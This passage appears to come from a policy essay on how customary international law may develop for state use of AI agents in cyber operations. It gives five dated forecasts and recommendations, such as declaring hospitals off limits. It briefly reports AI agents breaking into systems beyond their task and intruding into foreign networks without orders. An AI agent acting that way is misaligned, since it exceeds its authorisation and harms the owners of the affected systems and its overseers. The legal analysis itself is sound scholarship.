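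Military AI is at an earlier stage. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the UN secretary-general published his first report on the subject in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges. These took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that they could lead to a single permanent forum, but that this probably won't be easy because the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. There is some common ground. Argüello reports that General Assembly resolution 80/58 reaffirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, from early design to sale and use. Cyber diplomats agreed on a similar principle in 2013 and are still arguing about what it means in practice.

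### Five forecasts

Five forecasts seem reasonable on this evidence, though all are inferred from a small number of cases. They include dates so that events can prove them wrong.

States will use AI agents widely in cyber operations before any binding rule specifically covers agents. Drones and earlier cyber tools followed this course, and agents share the access to distant targets and rapid adoption that protected both from such rules. The forecast would be wrong if a treaty with specific limits on agents were in force by the end of 2030 with the United States and China as parties, or if good evidence showed by then that intelligence services had tried agents and largely abandoned them. Abandonment is unlikely given what a state-sponsored group had already achieved with agents in 2025.

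Customary law on how states may use AI agents will form slowly, and no specific rule will exist by the end of 2035, because of secrecy. A rule on satellites formed within a decade because everyone could see them, but hidden cyber operations have produced none. Khotcholava counted 37 national positions, which shows how few governments have explained their views even on ordinary hacking. This forecast would be wrong if an international court identified a customary rule on agents, or if leading states began to acknowledge their operations and defend them in legal terms that most others accepted.

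A duty to supervise the companies that build agents could form sooner. In 2026 several companies disclosed break-ins by their agents, which gave governments public incidents to react to. If ten or twenty states passed laws like the ones Australia is considering, and said that international law required them, the laws would be visible practice and the statements would show legal conviction. No state has yet said that international law requires such laws.

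The earliest agreements will protect a few narrow targets, most likely hospitals. A government rarely gains anything it would admit to wanting by shutting down a hospital, so a promise not to do it resembles the bans on blinding lasers and on bombs in orbit. Nuclear command systems are a less certain candidate. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that does not stop either state from sending an agent into the other's command networks. Access to those networks could be extremely valuable in a crisis, which makes a limit unlikely under Royse's theory, but the risk of setting off a nuclear war gives both sides a reason to want a limit. This forecast is wrong if, by the end of 2030, the United States and China have not both endorsed a public text that puts a named target off limits to AI agents. It is the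 least secure of the five forecasts because the two governments may not agree on anything.

When a state's own agent breaks into a foreign system without orders, the government will usually call it a malfunction, because claiming a right to break in would invite other states to do the same to its own networks. Britain's AI Security Institute described its agents' conduct as going beyond their task, and the warring governments of 1915 and 1940 likewise preferred making excuses to openly claiming a right. Under the Nicaragua test, such excuses tend to confirm a rule if the government accepts that one applied. Repeated excuses could still leave the rule with little practical effect, as they did with submarines. This forecast would be wrong if a government openly claimed a right for defensive agents to pursue attackers through any country's networks and met little protest.

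Finally, restraint that a state does not explain will have almost no legal effect. If a leading power privately decides not to let agents attack water systems and keeps to that decision for twenty years, other governments may never notice, and those that do may attribute it to caution rather than legal duty. The International Court of Justice could not find that states felt legally bound not to use nuclear weapons, even after fifty years of non-use that the whole world could see. This prediction would be wrong if a court inferred a duty from unexplained restraint with AI agents, or if a large group of states treated such restraint as binding.

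### What a leading state could do now

A state that wants its restraint to count toward customary law could start by declaring that the law already protects one particular target. Hospitals are an easy choice in wartime, because the Geneva Conventions protect them and the state need only affirm that this protection covers attacks by AI agents. Peacetime is harder for Britain and the United States, which deny that a remote intrusion is unlawful in itself. Either government could instead declare that a state violates the ban on force if it disables a hospital abroad in peacetime and patients foreseeably die, whether a person or an agent chose the hospital. This would extend a prohibition that both already accept, without requiring either to change its position on sovereignty.

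As with nuclear weapons, the statement should describe a duty of every state. The government could also make a binding promise about its own agents in case others reject its view of the law. It should not make the legal claim conditional on its rivals' behaviour, because a duty that ends when a rival breaks it looks like a bargain rather than a legal obligation.

The state's own forces then have to act on the claim. The state would put the rule in its military manual, write it into contracts with AI companies as a legal requirement, and order its agencies to design agents that stop when they lose contact with their operators. Because nobody can observe an operation that does not happen, it would also have to make its restraint visible. It could report its agents' unauthorised intrusions to the affected country within days, keep records that an agreed outside body could inspect after an incident,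 and invite other states to do the same. Because these reports would be embarrassing, they would be better evidence that the state believes the rule is legally binding than a promise that is easy to make.

Starting with hospitals would provide weaker evidence of customary law, because the International Law Commission gives more weight to conduct that goes against a state's interests, and few governments gain much from attacking hospitals. A limit on something more useful, such as hiding programs in foreign power grids, would be stronger evidence, but states have been least willing to accept limits of this kind. A leading state could partly make up for the weaker evidence by protesting in legal terms when an ally's AI agent disables a hospital, even if the ally calls it an accident.
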